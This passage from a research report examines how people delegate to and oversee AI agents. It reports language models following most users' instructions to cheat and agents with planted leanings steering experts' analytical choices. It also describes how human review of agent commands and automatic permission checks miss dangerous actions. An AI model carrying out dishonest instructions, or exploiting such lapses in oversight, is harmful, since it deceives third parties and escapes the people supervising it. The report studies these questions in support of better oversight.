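The value people place on control also depends on the decision. Schaap, a communication researcher, ran three experiments in which 841 people compared human and algorithmic agents for decisions about money or romance. The agents offered different amounts of control and different benefits. The experiments gave little evidence that people reject algorithms by default, and participants weighed control against benefits differently for the two kinds of decision. How much people value control in a forecasting task may therefore be a poor guide to what they would accept from a dating service.

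### Decisions that depend on taste

Many decisions that people might delegate have no correct answer. An investor who hates losing money and one who enjoys risk should hold different shares, and an agent serves each well only if it chooses as that investor would want. For such decisions, q has to measure how well the agent's choices match the person's preferences.

TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* summarises an experiment, run with Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt and Chris Starmer, in which people could delegate choices between lotteries. Most were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximised average winnings, but clearly fewer delegated to one that tried to predict their choices from earlier ones. People became more likely to abandon the predictive algorithm after a lottery paid nothing, but not the one that maximised average winnings. They may have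 considered average winnings a better standard than their own habits, or found the simpler rule easier to justify to themselves after a loss.

People can also describe their preferences to a language model in words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), 296 people chose between pairs of lotteries and then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They later made 13 more similar choices, unaware that the researchers would use these to check the AI's accuracy. This check measures how well the agent would have represented each person, which a delegation rate does not.

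Without such a measure, people may assume that the agent shares their preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants earned money for accurately predicting what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user in problems about risk, patience, sharing and strategy. Participants' own choices in some problems predicted what they expected the model to choose in related ones. A cautious person would thus tend to expect cautious choices from the model and might delegate to it for that reason, without having learned anything about the system.

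### Delegation and dishonesty

People can also delegate to avoid doing something unpleasant themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with a standard test of honesty in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and reported the results. They earned 1 cent for each reported 1, rising to 6 cents for each reported 6, so they could earn more by lying.

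In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them, using one of three methods of instruction. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. The results were nearly the same in both.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
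| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example reports from which the machine would learn | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral cost of cheating. A participant who tells the machine to report a 6 for every 1 has to state the lie explicitly, while one who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. This is a form of moral distance, in which people feel less responsible for a wrong they commit through someone or something else.

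The figure for the dial needs some care because the researchers counted only one of its seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, as honest. People setting it at random would therefore have appeared honest about 14% of the time. The researchers reached the same main conclusions when they analysed the reported numbers instead, although random settings would presumably have raised those too. This objection applies less to the other two interfaces, and more people cheated through them than when reporting for themselves.

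The second study also shows how little a delegation rate can reveal. About half of the participants delegated regardless of the interface, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would delegate when the interface let them cheat without saying so. The rate was the same in a group where three quarters gave honest instructions and in one where about 15% did.

Those who delegated also could not have expected the machine to do a better job. Reporting a die roll takes no skill, so q − p is zero, and people who wanted to cheat could have earned just as much by lying themselves. Some may have delegated to avoid a tedious task, to see what the machine would do, or to gain moral distance. Because the interface did not change the delegation rate, the study gives stronger evidence that delegation makes people more willing to cheat than that people delegate in order to cheat.

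A supplementary study comes closer to the second claim. Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent after seeing a series of its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine. They relied on the agent's record, probably judged it correctly, and wanted an agent that would deceive the experimenter for their benefit.

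People delegated selfish decisions to human agents before AI was available. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants chose who would divide money on their behalf, and tended to choose those who would give the least away. In the paper's own experiment, as its title indicates, delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a group game. Since delegation does not always make people more selfish, researchers cannot assume that people who delegate have a bad motive, just as they cannot assume that those people trust the agent.

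Köbis and colleagues used language models so that they could compare human and machine agents given the same kind of written instructions. They found no evidence that the 390 people who wrote instructions for the die-roll task asked machines to cheat more than humans. In a second task, participants reported income on which they owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Those instructing a machine intended it to declare 82.9% of the income, compared with 85.0% for a human agent, a small but statistically significant difference.

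Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which have since been replaced, so current rates may differ. After trying both kinds of delegation, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

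### Project Deal

In the experiments so far, participants delegated small, well-defined decisions. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents bought and sold employees' real belongings for them. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what price, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each had a $100 budget. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting anyone. In the market whose results were binding, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

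Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants did not know about the difference.

Agents running the stronger model, Opus, got better terms than those running Haiku. For the same item, Opus agents obtained $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, in a market with a median price of $12. People with an Opus agent also completed about two more deals. The same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices, so tougher instructions did not appear to make up for a weaker model.

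Participants saw and rated the results of all four runs before learning which one was real. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), ratings averaged 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

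The survey was too small to rule out that some of them did. Of the 28 people, 17 preferred their Opus results, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 42% to 76%, which is consistent with no preference or a fairly strong one for Opus. People with Opus agents also rated their satisfaction 0.217 points higher on a seven-point scale. That gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.378), but a true gap of around 0.7 points would also fit the data. An average fairness rating near 4 can result from deals that people considered unfair in opposite directions. The 11 who preferred their Haiku results were not necessarily mistaken, since they may have liked the items better and cared little about a few dollars.

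Even so, the results are a reason not to treat satisfaction as evidence of well-placed reliance. A seller who gets $38 for a broken bicycle may be delighted, not knowing that another agent could have got $65. An ordinary user, who sees only one set of results, would have even less chance of noticing a poor agent than participants in Project Deal, who could compare four.

Anthropic did not include a run in which employees negotiated for themselves, so the experiment shows that one agent bargained better than another, but not whether either did better than its user would have. The 46% of participants who said they would pay for such a service may have valued the time it saved, the fun of watching it, or prices they had no way of judging. The participants were also volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which makes the agents.

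### Interpreting a delegation rate

To interpret a delegation rate, a researcher needs to know how accurate the person and the system are, and how much the person values control. The researcher also needs to know what the person believes about both accuracies, because people act on their beliefs. Suppose four people can each delegate to an AI that is right 75% of the time, and each person earns $1 for a correct answer and no bonus for delegating.

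| Person | Own accuracy | Believed own accuracy | Believed AI accuracy | Value of control | Effect of not delegating on expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More skilled than the AI | 85% | 85% | 75% | 0 | +10 cents |
| Overconfident | 60% | 80% | 75% | 0 | −15 cents |
| Distrusts the AI | 60% | 60% | 50% | 0 | −15 cents |
| Likes to decide | 60% | 60% | 75% | 20 cents | −15 cents |

None of the four delegates, so each has a delegation rate of zero. Evidence of the AI's accuracy would change the mind of the person who distrusts it, but the overconfident person already knows how accurate it is and needs to see their own results. The person who likes to decide gives up 15 cents by not delegating, but making the decision is worth 20 cents to them, so they have no reason to change their mind.

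A high delegation rate is just as ambiguous. Some people would pay to avoid a decision because it is boring or they don't want to be blamed for it, so control has negative value for them. They may delegate to a system they think makes worse decisions than they do.

If researchers know a person's value of control and believed own accuracy, they can use the menu of bonuses to work out how accurate the person thinks the AI is:

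believed AI accuracy = believed own accuracy + (v − x) / w

The person who distrusts the AI would start to delegate at a bonus of 10 cents, which implies a belief that the AI is accurate 50% of the time (0.60 − 0.10). This belief is a much closer measure of trust than the delegation rate, and researchers can compare it with the AI's true accuracy of 75%.

A person may demand a larger bonus for delegating because they want more to decide for themselves or because they think less of the AI, so experimenters have to measure the value of control separately. One way is to offer a second menu for a task where the person and the AI obviously have the same chance of being right, such as guessing a coin toss. Any bonus the person demands there reflects the value of control in that task, though they may care more about controlling a decision that matters to them.

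## Planted errors and hidden preferences in professional work

A menu of bonuses can show how accurate someone thinks an AI system is, but only in small, repeated tasks with a fixed payment for each. Professional work rarely consists of such tasks. A developer who approves an agent's commands, or an analyst who chooses a statistical method with an agent's help, makes each decision once, among many others, and may not know afterwards how much the agent influenced it. Researchers can still measure that influence if they control what the agent shows the person.

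Researchers can plant an error. If a tester replaces a harmless command with a dangerous one, the tester knows it should be rejected, and anyone who approves it has relied on the agent when they should not have. For decisions with no right answer, researchers can randomise which option the agent favours. For example, a coin toss could decide whether an agent argues for method A or method B. Because the toss is unrelated to which method is better, analysts who made up their own minds would choose A equally often either way. If they choose A more often when the agent argues for it, the agent caused the difference.

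Neither technique relies on people's own accounts, which can be wrong even when the people are experienced. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the prices swayed them as much as the students. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

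### One dangerous command per session

In a test of permission prompts, published in August 2026, Anthropic planted an error by showing 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command partway through each session. The company had hired the testers, all professionals, through a research vendor for a coding study. Approving the command did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

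Planting only one command per session helps capture how people normally work, since someone who notices a planted command will probably read later prompts more carefully. But chance affects whether a person catches a single command, so one response is weak evidence of how careful that person is, and the design instead measures the catch rate of a group.

The testers' catch rate was 13.6% (143 of 1,053). The large sample makes the 95% confidence interval narrow, from about 12% to 16%. This interval reflects chance in who took part but not the choice of commands. The rate might have been lower with subtler commands or higher with cruder ones.

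Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. They rejected about 17% of those that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Habit and fatigue are the obvious explanations. Testers may also have learned from experience, since 50 harmless prompts in a row are some evidence that the next one will be harmless.

However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start. Randomly assigning the planted command's position would largely solve this problem, provided that slow and fast testers were equally likely to reach each position. Without random assignment, the figures are good evidence that long sessions and missed commands go together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other.

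### What the testers and the software each missed

Anthropic ran the same commands through the automatic check it was about to make the default. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers rejected 6 that the check had allowed. The other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
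|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The two catch rates differ by 75 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73 to 78.

The table also shows that testers rejected 15% of the dangerous commands that the check blocked (137 of 937) but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.005). Perhaps the commands the check missed also looked less alarming to people. If the testers had reviewed everything the check allowed, and behaved as they did in the study, the number of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 937 to 943.

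That calculation may be unfair to human reviewers, because a person who checks only a few doubtful commands a day might read them properly. The study did not test this. Its testers reviewed the agent's commands one after another, which seems to wear down people's attention.

To tell whether reviewers can distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones, a researcher needs both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe commands they reject. A check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones but been useless. A tester who rejected one prompt in seven at random, without reading any of them, would have had a catch rate of about 14%.

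Anthropic reported no false-alarm rate for the testers or for the check in this experiment. If the testers rejected 3% of safe commands, the rate at which users reject prompts in ordinary work, they were four or five times as likely to reject a dangerous command as a safe one, and so had some ability to spot danger. After 50 prompts, the rejection rates would be 5% for dangerous commands and 3% for safe ones, leaving hardly any of that ability. But the 3% comes from different people doing different work. The testers' own responses to the unaltered prompts would settle the question, and the vendor could presumably have recorded them.

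It is also hard to know how the setting affected the testers. They may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, so a tester who approved a command to delete a database might not approve it at work. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. A developer at work has more reason to read each prompt but also has deadlines, so the catch rate at work could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

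Anthropic also had the same commercial interest in this result as in its approval figures, and it built the software that competed with the testers. This does not make the counts wrong, and it would take a large bias to produce a gap of 75 points. But a different choice of commands could have changed both catch rates, and the article does not describe the commands in enough detail to judge how typical they were.

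Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI agent security, found the main conclusion easy to believe because he thinks nobody can stay careful while clicking "OK" every few steps. He pointed out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about its resistance to attack. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The study's figures suggest that this advice will do little good unless people review those actions more carefully than the testers did.

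### An agent with randomly assigned preferences

Many professional decisions have several reasonable answers, whereas a dangerous command has a correct response. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people often assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter. In this view, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, and the expert decides what to measure and what the results mean.

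Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tests whether one thing causes another. Each used Claude Code to analyse data about a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or discontinue it. The cooperative's board wanted an improvement of roughly 3% to 4%.

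The analysis involved four decisions, and the recommendation was a fifth. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options that Anthropic's researchers set for each.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare productivity levels, adjusting for other differences | Difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time |
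| Which farms to assess | All members of the cooperative | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight the farms | By how much each produces | Equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue the service | Extend it to all farms |

Choices like these can change the conclusion without anyone making a mistake. Suppose nine small farms each gain 5% from the advice, and one large farm, which produces as much as the other nine together, gains nothing. The average gain is 4.5% if each farm counts equally, which is above the board's threshold, but 2.5% if farms are weighted by production, which is below it. A cooperative that wants to help as many members as possible might prefer the first figure, and one that wants a bigger total harvest might prefer the second.

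For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and participants did not know this. The agent made the best honest case it could for that option. The researchers instructed it not to misrepresent the data and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

Across the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. If the agents had had no influence, the expected figure would have been 50%, because a coin flip determined which option each agent favoured. An analyst who always preferred difference-in-differences, or who chose at random, would still have matched the agent half the time.

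The size of the influence follows from the same reasoning. If participants chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when the agent opposed it, the agent's lean changed the probability by

0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72,

or 72 percentage points, which is the effect that Herdağdelen and colleagues report (p < 0.001). As long as nobody chose an option just because the agent opposed it, one can read this as the share of decisions that the coin settled. In about 72% of cases, the same analyst with the same data would have chosen the other method if the coin had landed the other way. In the remaining 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice regardless, and half of those choices happened to match the agent's lean.

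The agent strongly influenced every type of analytical decision. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report on the trial, participants followed the agent on 92% of choices about how to measure productivity, 90% about weighting, 82% about the method of comparison, and 81% about which farms to assess.

Many participants may have had no opinion on these questions until the agent raised them, in which case they gave up little by adopting its suggestion. Obozrevatel therefore also examines decisions on which participants had taken a side before the agent argued for one. In these cases, participants switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. The 6% shows how often people changed their minds for other reasons, much like the chance correction that Jones and colleagues used in their experiments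 on advice. The agent's disagreement raised the switch rate by an estimated 53 points, so participants did not adopt the agent's preferences only when they had none of their own.

凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, also reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. With only 50 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate difference between junior and senior analysts, for example, but it provides no evidence that experience or scepticism protects people.

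### Deference without error

The trial measures deference, meaning how far participants' choices depended on which option the agent favoured. It cannot be used to measure overreliance or to calculate Schemmer and colleagues' ratios. Both options were defensible for every decision, so analysts could not make a mistake by following the agent or avoid one by resisting it.

Herdağdelen and colleagues also leave open whether participants were persuaded by the agent or just went along with it. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article on the trial, objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not mean giving up intellectual independence. That is a fair point, since an analyst who hears a good case for weighting farms equally, thinks it over and accepts it has behaved reasonably.

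Still, the analyst in this example heard a case for only one option. The agent would have made an equally good case for the other if the coin had landed the other way. If participants had weighed the best arguments on both sides, the coin toss should have made much less difference. The researchers suggest that agents present the strongest arguments for both options, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. A trial comparing such an agent with the one-sided agent would help show how much of the 72-point effect came from hearing only one side.

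Deference can also do harm that no single analyst could detect. Suppose ten teams study the same question, and each team left to itself would be equally likely to choose either of two methods. The chance that at least eight of them would choose a particular method is about 5%. If all ten use the same model, which favours that method, and each follows it 86% of the time, the chance rises to about 85%. A reader might take this agreement as strong evidence for the method, although it mostly reflects one model's preference. In the trial, the researchers flipped the coins separately for each participant, so the leans differed between agents, but people who use the same commercial model are all exposed to the same leans.

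The agents in the trial probably leaned more strongly than ordinary agents do, because the researchers had strengthened their leanings to measure the effect. According to Obozrevatel, the researchers warned that the influence could be weaker in everyday work, depending on the analyst's views, how clearly the task is defined and how the model behaves. The cooperative was also fictional, so participants had no real client and no earlier work to stay consistent with. The 86% is best read as a measure of how far experts will follow an agent that argues steadily for one side. To learn how often this happens in practice, researchers would also need to know how strongly ordinary models favour one method over another.

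Experiments with known answers can show the harm directly. TecnoAndroid describes July 2026 research by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say they did not know. People who saw deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI were much less likely to admit ignorance and about a third as accurate as people without the AI, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. Unlike Herdağdelen and colleagues' participants, these people were not experts working in their own field, and neither study shows how often experts accept an agent's bad methodological advice.

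Some evidence on experts and known errors comes from medicine. The Transmitter also describes a study in which 50 professional mammogram readers examined cases with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the study measured missed cancers, whereas the trial with the cooperative measured only changes of method.

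### The effect on the final recommendation

The agent's lean had a smaller effect on whether participants recommended extending the service. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, 54% recommended extending it when the agent favoured doing so and 36% when the agent favoured the alternative. The paper's main estimate of the effect is 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

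The evidence may be weaker than that p-value suggests. TecnoAndroid reports that it comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. A two-sided test would roughly double it, to about 0.14. These figures imply a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −5 to +40 points, so the trial is compatible with both no effect on the recommendation and a large one. Without adjustment for participants' characteristics, the one-sided p-value was 0.037. Whether the result is statistically significant therefore depends on the adjustment, so it should not carry much weight either way.

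The effect may be smaller because participants already had an estimate of the service's benefit and a threshold to compare it with when they made their recommendation, which left less room for judgement. Someone who had found a gain of 6% would need a reason to recommend closing the service. The researchers also tested whether agents could get participants to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. The estimated effect was 23 points, but this too could be due to chance (p = 0.110).

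The agent may still have affected the recommendations indirectly, despite its weak effect at the last step, because it had already influenced the choices that produced the estimate. In the example of the ten farms, an agent that persuaded an analyst to weight farms equally would have moved the estimate from 2.5% to 4.5%, and the analyst could then have recommended extending the service without further encouragement. Herdağdelen and colleagues looked for this indirect influence by predicting the recommendations from the agents' leans on the four analytical decisions. Among participants who recommended either extending or discontinuing the service, these predictions were correct 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

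The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and it deserves some caution. Four coin flips have 16 possible outcomes, so each outcome had only about three participants. With so few, a pattern that fits one trial well may predict the next group's recommendations less accurately. But the mechanism is simple arithmetic, and it would be surprising if choices that move an estimate across a threshold didn't affect recommendations based on that threshold.

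An auditor who checked only whether each recommendation matched its estimate would therefore miss most of the agent's influence. For this reason, Turner, a data scientist, wants to be able to explain why each choice fits the research question and how the conclusion would change under the alternatives. Reporting the cooperative's result as "4.5% or 2.5%, depending on the weighting" would reveal a choice that a single figure hides, whoever made that choice.

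### What the analysts wrote about their choices

After the task, participants answered questions about what they had chosen and why. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. Of those who completed the questionnaire, 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

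The 77% figure suggests that participants took arguments from the agent, but it has no baseline. If there is one standard argument for difference-in-differences, anyone who chooses the method will probably give it, with or without an agent. A researcher could find out how many arguments came from the agent by counting how often people who chose the same method without its help gave the same reasons. The nearly identical wording is stronger evidence, since two people seldom phrase an argument the same way by accident.

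The 15% can also be interpreted in more than one way. People asked to justify a method normally give reasons for it without saying where those reasons came from. An economist convinced by a colleague might also leave the colleague out. Not mentioning the AI agent is therefore different from denying its influence, as the estate agents did. But someone who reads only the written justification will usually not know that an agent was involved.

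Obozrevatel reports that the agent influenced participants who thought of the recommendation as their own about as much as those who credited the agent with the leading role. According to Mediafax, participants who had followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others. A manager could not have identified the most dependent analysts by asking them how much they had relied on AI.

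### The eleven analysts without an agent

The researchers recruited 61 analysts, 11 of whom chose to work without an agent. Three of the 50 who used an agent (6%) made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who worked without one (55%). The median time was 65 minutes with an agent and 90 minutes without.

Some news reports present this as a benefit of AI, but it may partly reflect which analysts chose to use it. 凤凰网, for example, writes that serious flaws fell to 6% after analysts used AI. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with such small numbers. But the analysts decided whether to use an agent, and the coin flips decided only what the agents favoured. Mediafax notes that those who worked without AI had less experience on average. Less experienced analysts would probably be slower and make more errors anyway, and the two groups may also have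 differed in ways that nobody recorded.

The trial therefore provides strong evidence that the agent's preferences changed what analysts chose, but weak evidence about whether analysts are better off with an agent. They may well be, since an agent that writes correct code could prevent many serious errors while also settling the judgement calls. To measure both effects, researchers would have to randomly assign some analysts to work without AI.

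### Perceived and measured speed

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already used random assignment of this kind to test whether AI makes software developers faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), it recruited 16 developers to work on 246 tasks from projects that most of them had worked on for years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

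The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

Unlike Anthropic's testers, these developers were doing real work on software they cared about, so a lack of stakes does not explain the result. They were also selective, using fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, and they spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. Perhaps the work felt faster because it took less effort. Many companies survey their staff about how much time AI saves them, and these developers would have given a wrong answer.

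The slowdown finding is now out of date. The study covered 16 developers who knew their own projects unusually well, and they used tools from early 2025 that much more capable agents have since replaced. METR began a larger study in August 2025 and published preliminary results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI than without it (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

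METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. They probably expected AI to help most with those tasks, so the estimates may understate the speed-up. Developers who run several agents at once are also hard to time, since they can work on something else while an agent finishes a task.

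The developers gave up paid work rather than do without AI. This reluctance is a behavioural measure, and strong evidence that they valued the tools. However, the developers in the first study also thought that AI was helping them, and their task times showed that it was not. METR concluded that developers had probably become faster with AI by early 2026 but that it could not tell from its data by how much, and it began to redesign the experiment.

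## Records of how developers supervise deployed agents

METR struggled to run its second experiment because developers did not want to work without AI. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying the records kept by the tools those developers use. These records describe real work, sometimes by hundreds of thousands of people. But researchers cannot control who uses the agent or for what, and they seldom know whether relying on it turned out well.

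Each step of working with a coding agent leaves a different kind of record. In each turn, the developer writes a prompt, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Developers on a shared project then usually submit the result as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can comment on, approve and merge.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
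|---|---|---|
| Approval | The user let a proposed action go ahead | Whether the user read it |
| Interruption | The user stopped the agent during a turn | Whether the user had spotted a mistake |
| Permission setting | Which actions the agent can take without asking | Whether a backup or an isolated test machine limits the damage |
| Turn length | How long the agent worked before stopping | Whether the user was watching |
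| Review before merging | A colleague commented on the change or approved it | How closely the colleague looked |
| Reversion | Someone undid a merged change | How many faults nobody noticed |

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the agent still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

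Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise agents in a different way, because users who had just stopped paying attention should interrupt less, and these users did not. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to stop the agent, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong.

Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support this. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is the kind of supervision Anthropic has in mind. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. The log also doesn't record mistakes that users failed to notice.

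Some of the rise in interruptions may follow directly from the rise in auto-approval, because a user who no longer sees prompts can stop a bad action only by interrupting. Suppose experience changed nothing except the share of auto-approved sessions, and all sessions had the same number of turns. Interruption rates of 1% in manually approved sessions and 21% in auto-approved ones would then produce the whole increase:

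0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

A gap that large seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also interrupt more within the same mode. Anthropic could check this by comparing new and experienced users within each mode.

### Other explanations for the trend

Anthropic acknowledges that the product's default settings may account for part of the increase. New users had to approve every action until they found the setting that turned the prompts off, and some may have preferred to work without prompts from the start.

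The users with 750 sessions are also unusual. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published its analysis on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent would have left long before reaching 750 sessions. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users always auto-approve and the other 800 never do. If 160 of the first group and 240 of the second keep using the product, the share who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. Researchers could check for this effect by looking at the early sessions of the people who later reached 750.

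Experienced users might also auto-approve more because they have learned which jobs are easy enough to leave to the agent. Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, which run on its models, suggest otherwise, since people were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but 67% of those on the most complex. However, a complex task is not necessarily dangerous. An agent can spend hours on a difficult calculation without being able to damage anything, while a one-line change to a payment system could be expensive. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would explain some of their interruptions.

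The agent also improved during the study. Anthropic released a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, so a user's 750th session may have been with a better agent than their first. If users relied on the agent more because it had improved, their reliance would be closer to what Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is some evidence that reliance rose as performance improved, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

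### How long agents work alone

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic attributes the rise partly to growing trust among heavy users, because it was gradual and did not jump when new models came out. However, turn length also depends on how fast the model works and how large a task the user sets, and the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

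OpenAI has published similar records for its coding agent, Codex. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. Nobody can watch three agents day and night, so much of that work must have gone unsupervised as it happened, though the employees may have checked the results afterwards.

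OpenAI's staff are not typical users. In the week before 11 June, 28.6% of them ran five or more agents at once at some point, while about two thirds of outside users never ran two at the same time. But outside users are also giving agents larger tasks than before. The share of individual users who set Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model estimated those hours from the wording of the requests.

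### Why approval rates cannot show vigilance

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users approve 93% of permission prompts. It later reported that they approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits.

An approval rate depends on how many of the prompts are dangerous as well as on how carefully people read them. If d is the share of prompts that are dangerous, c is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then

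approval rate = 1 − [d × c + (1 − d) × f].

If 10 of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous commands, a perfect reviewer rejects those 10 and approves the other 990, for an approval rate of 99%. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands, as the testers did in Anthropic's planted-error test, and wrongly refuses 3% of the safe ones would reject about 1 dangerous command and 30 safe ones, for an approval rate of about 97%.

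| Reviewer | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Catches everything but is overcautious | 100% | 3% | 96.0% |
| Catches as many as Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 3% | 96.9% |
| Rejects 3% at random without reading | 3% | 3% | 97.0% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100.0% |

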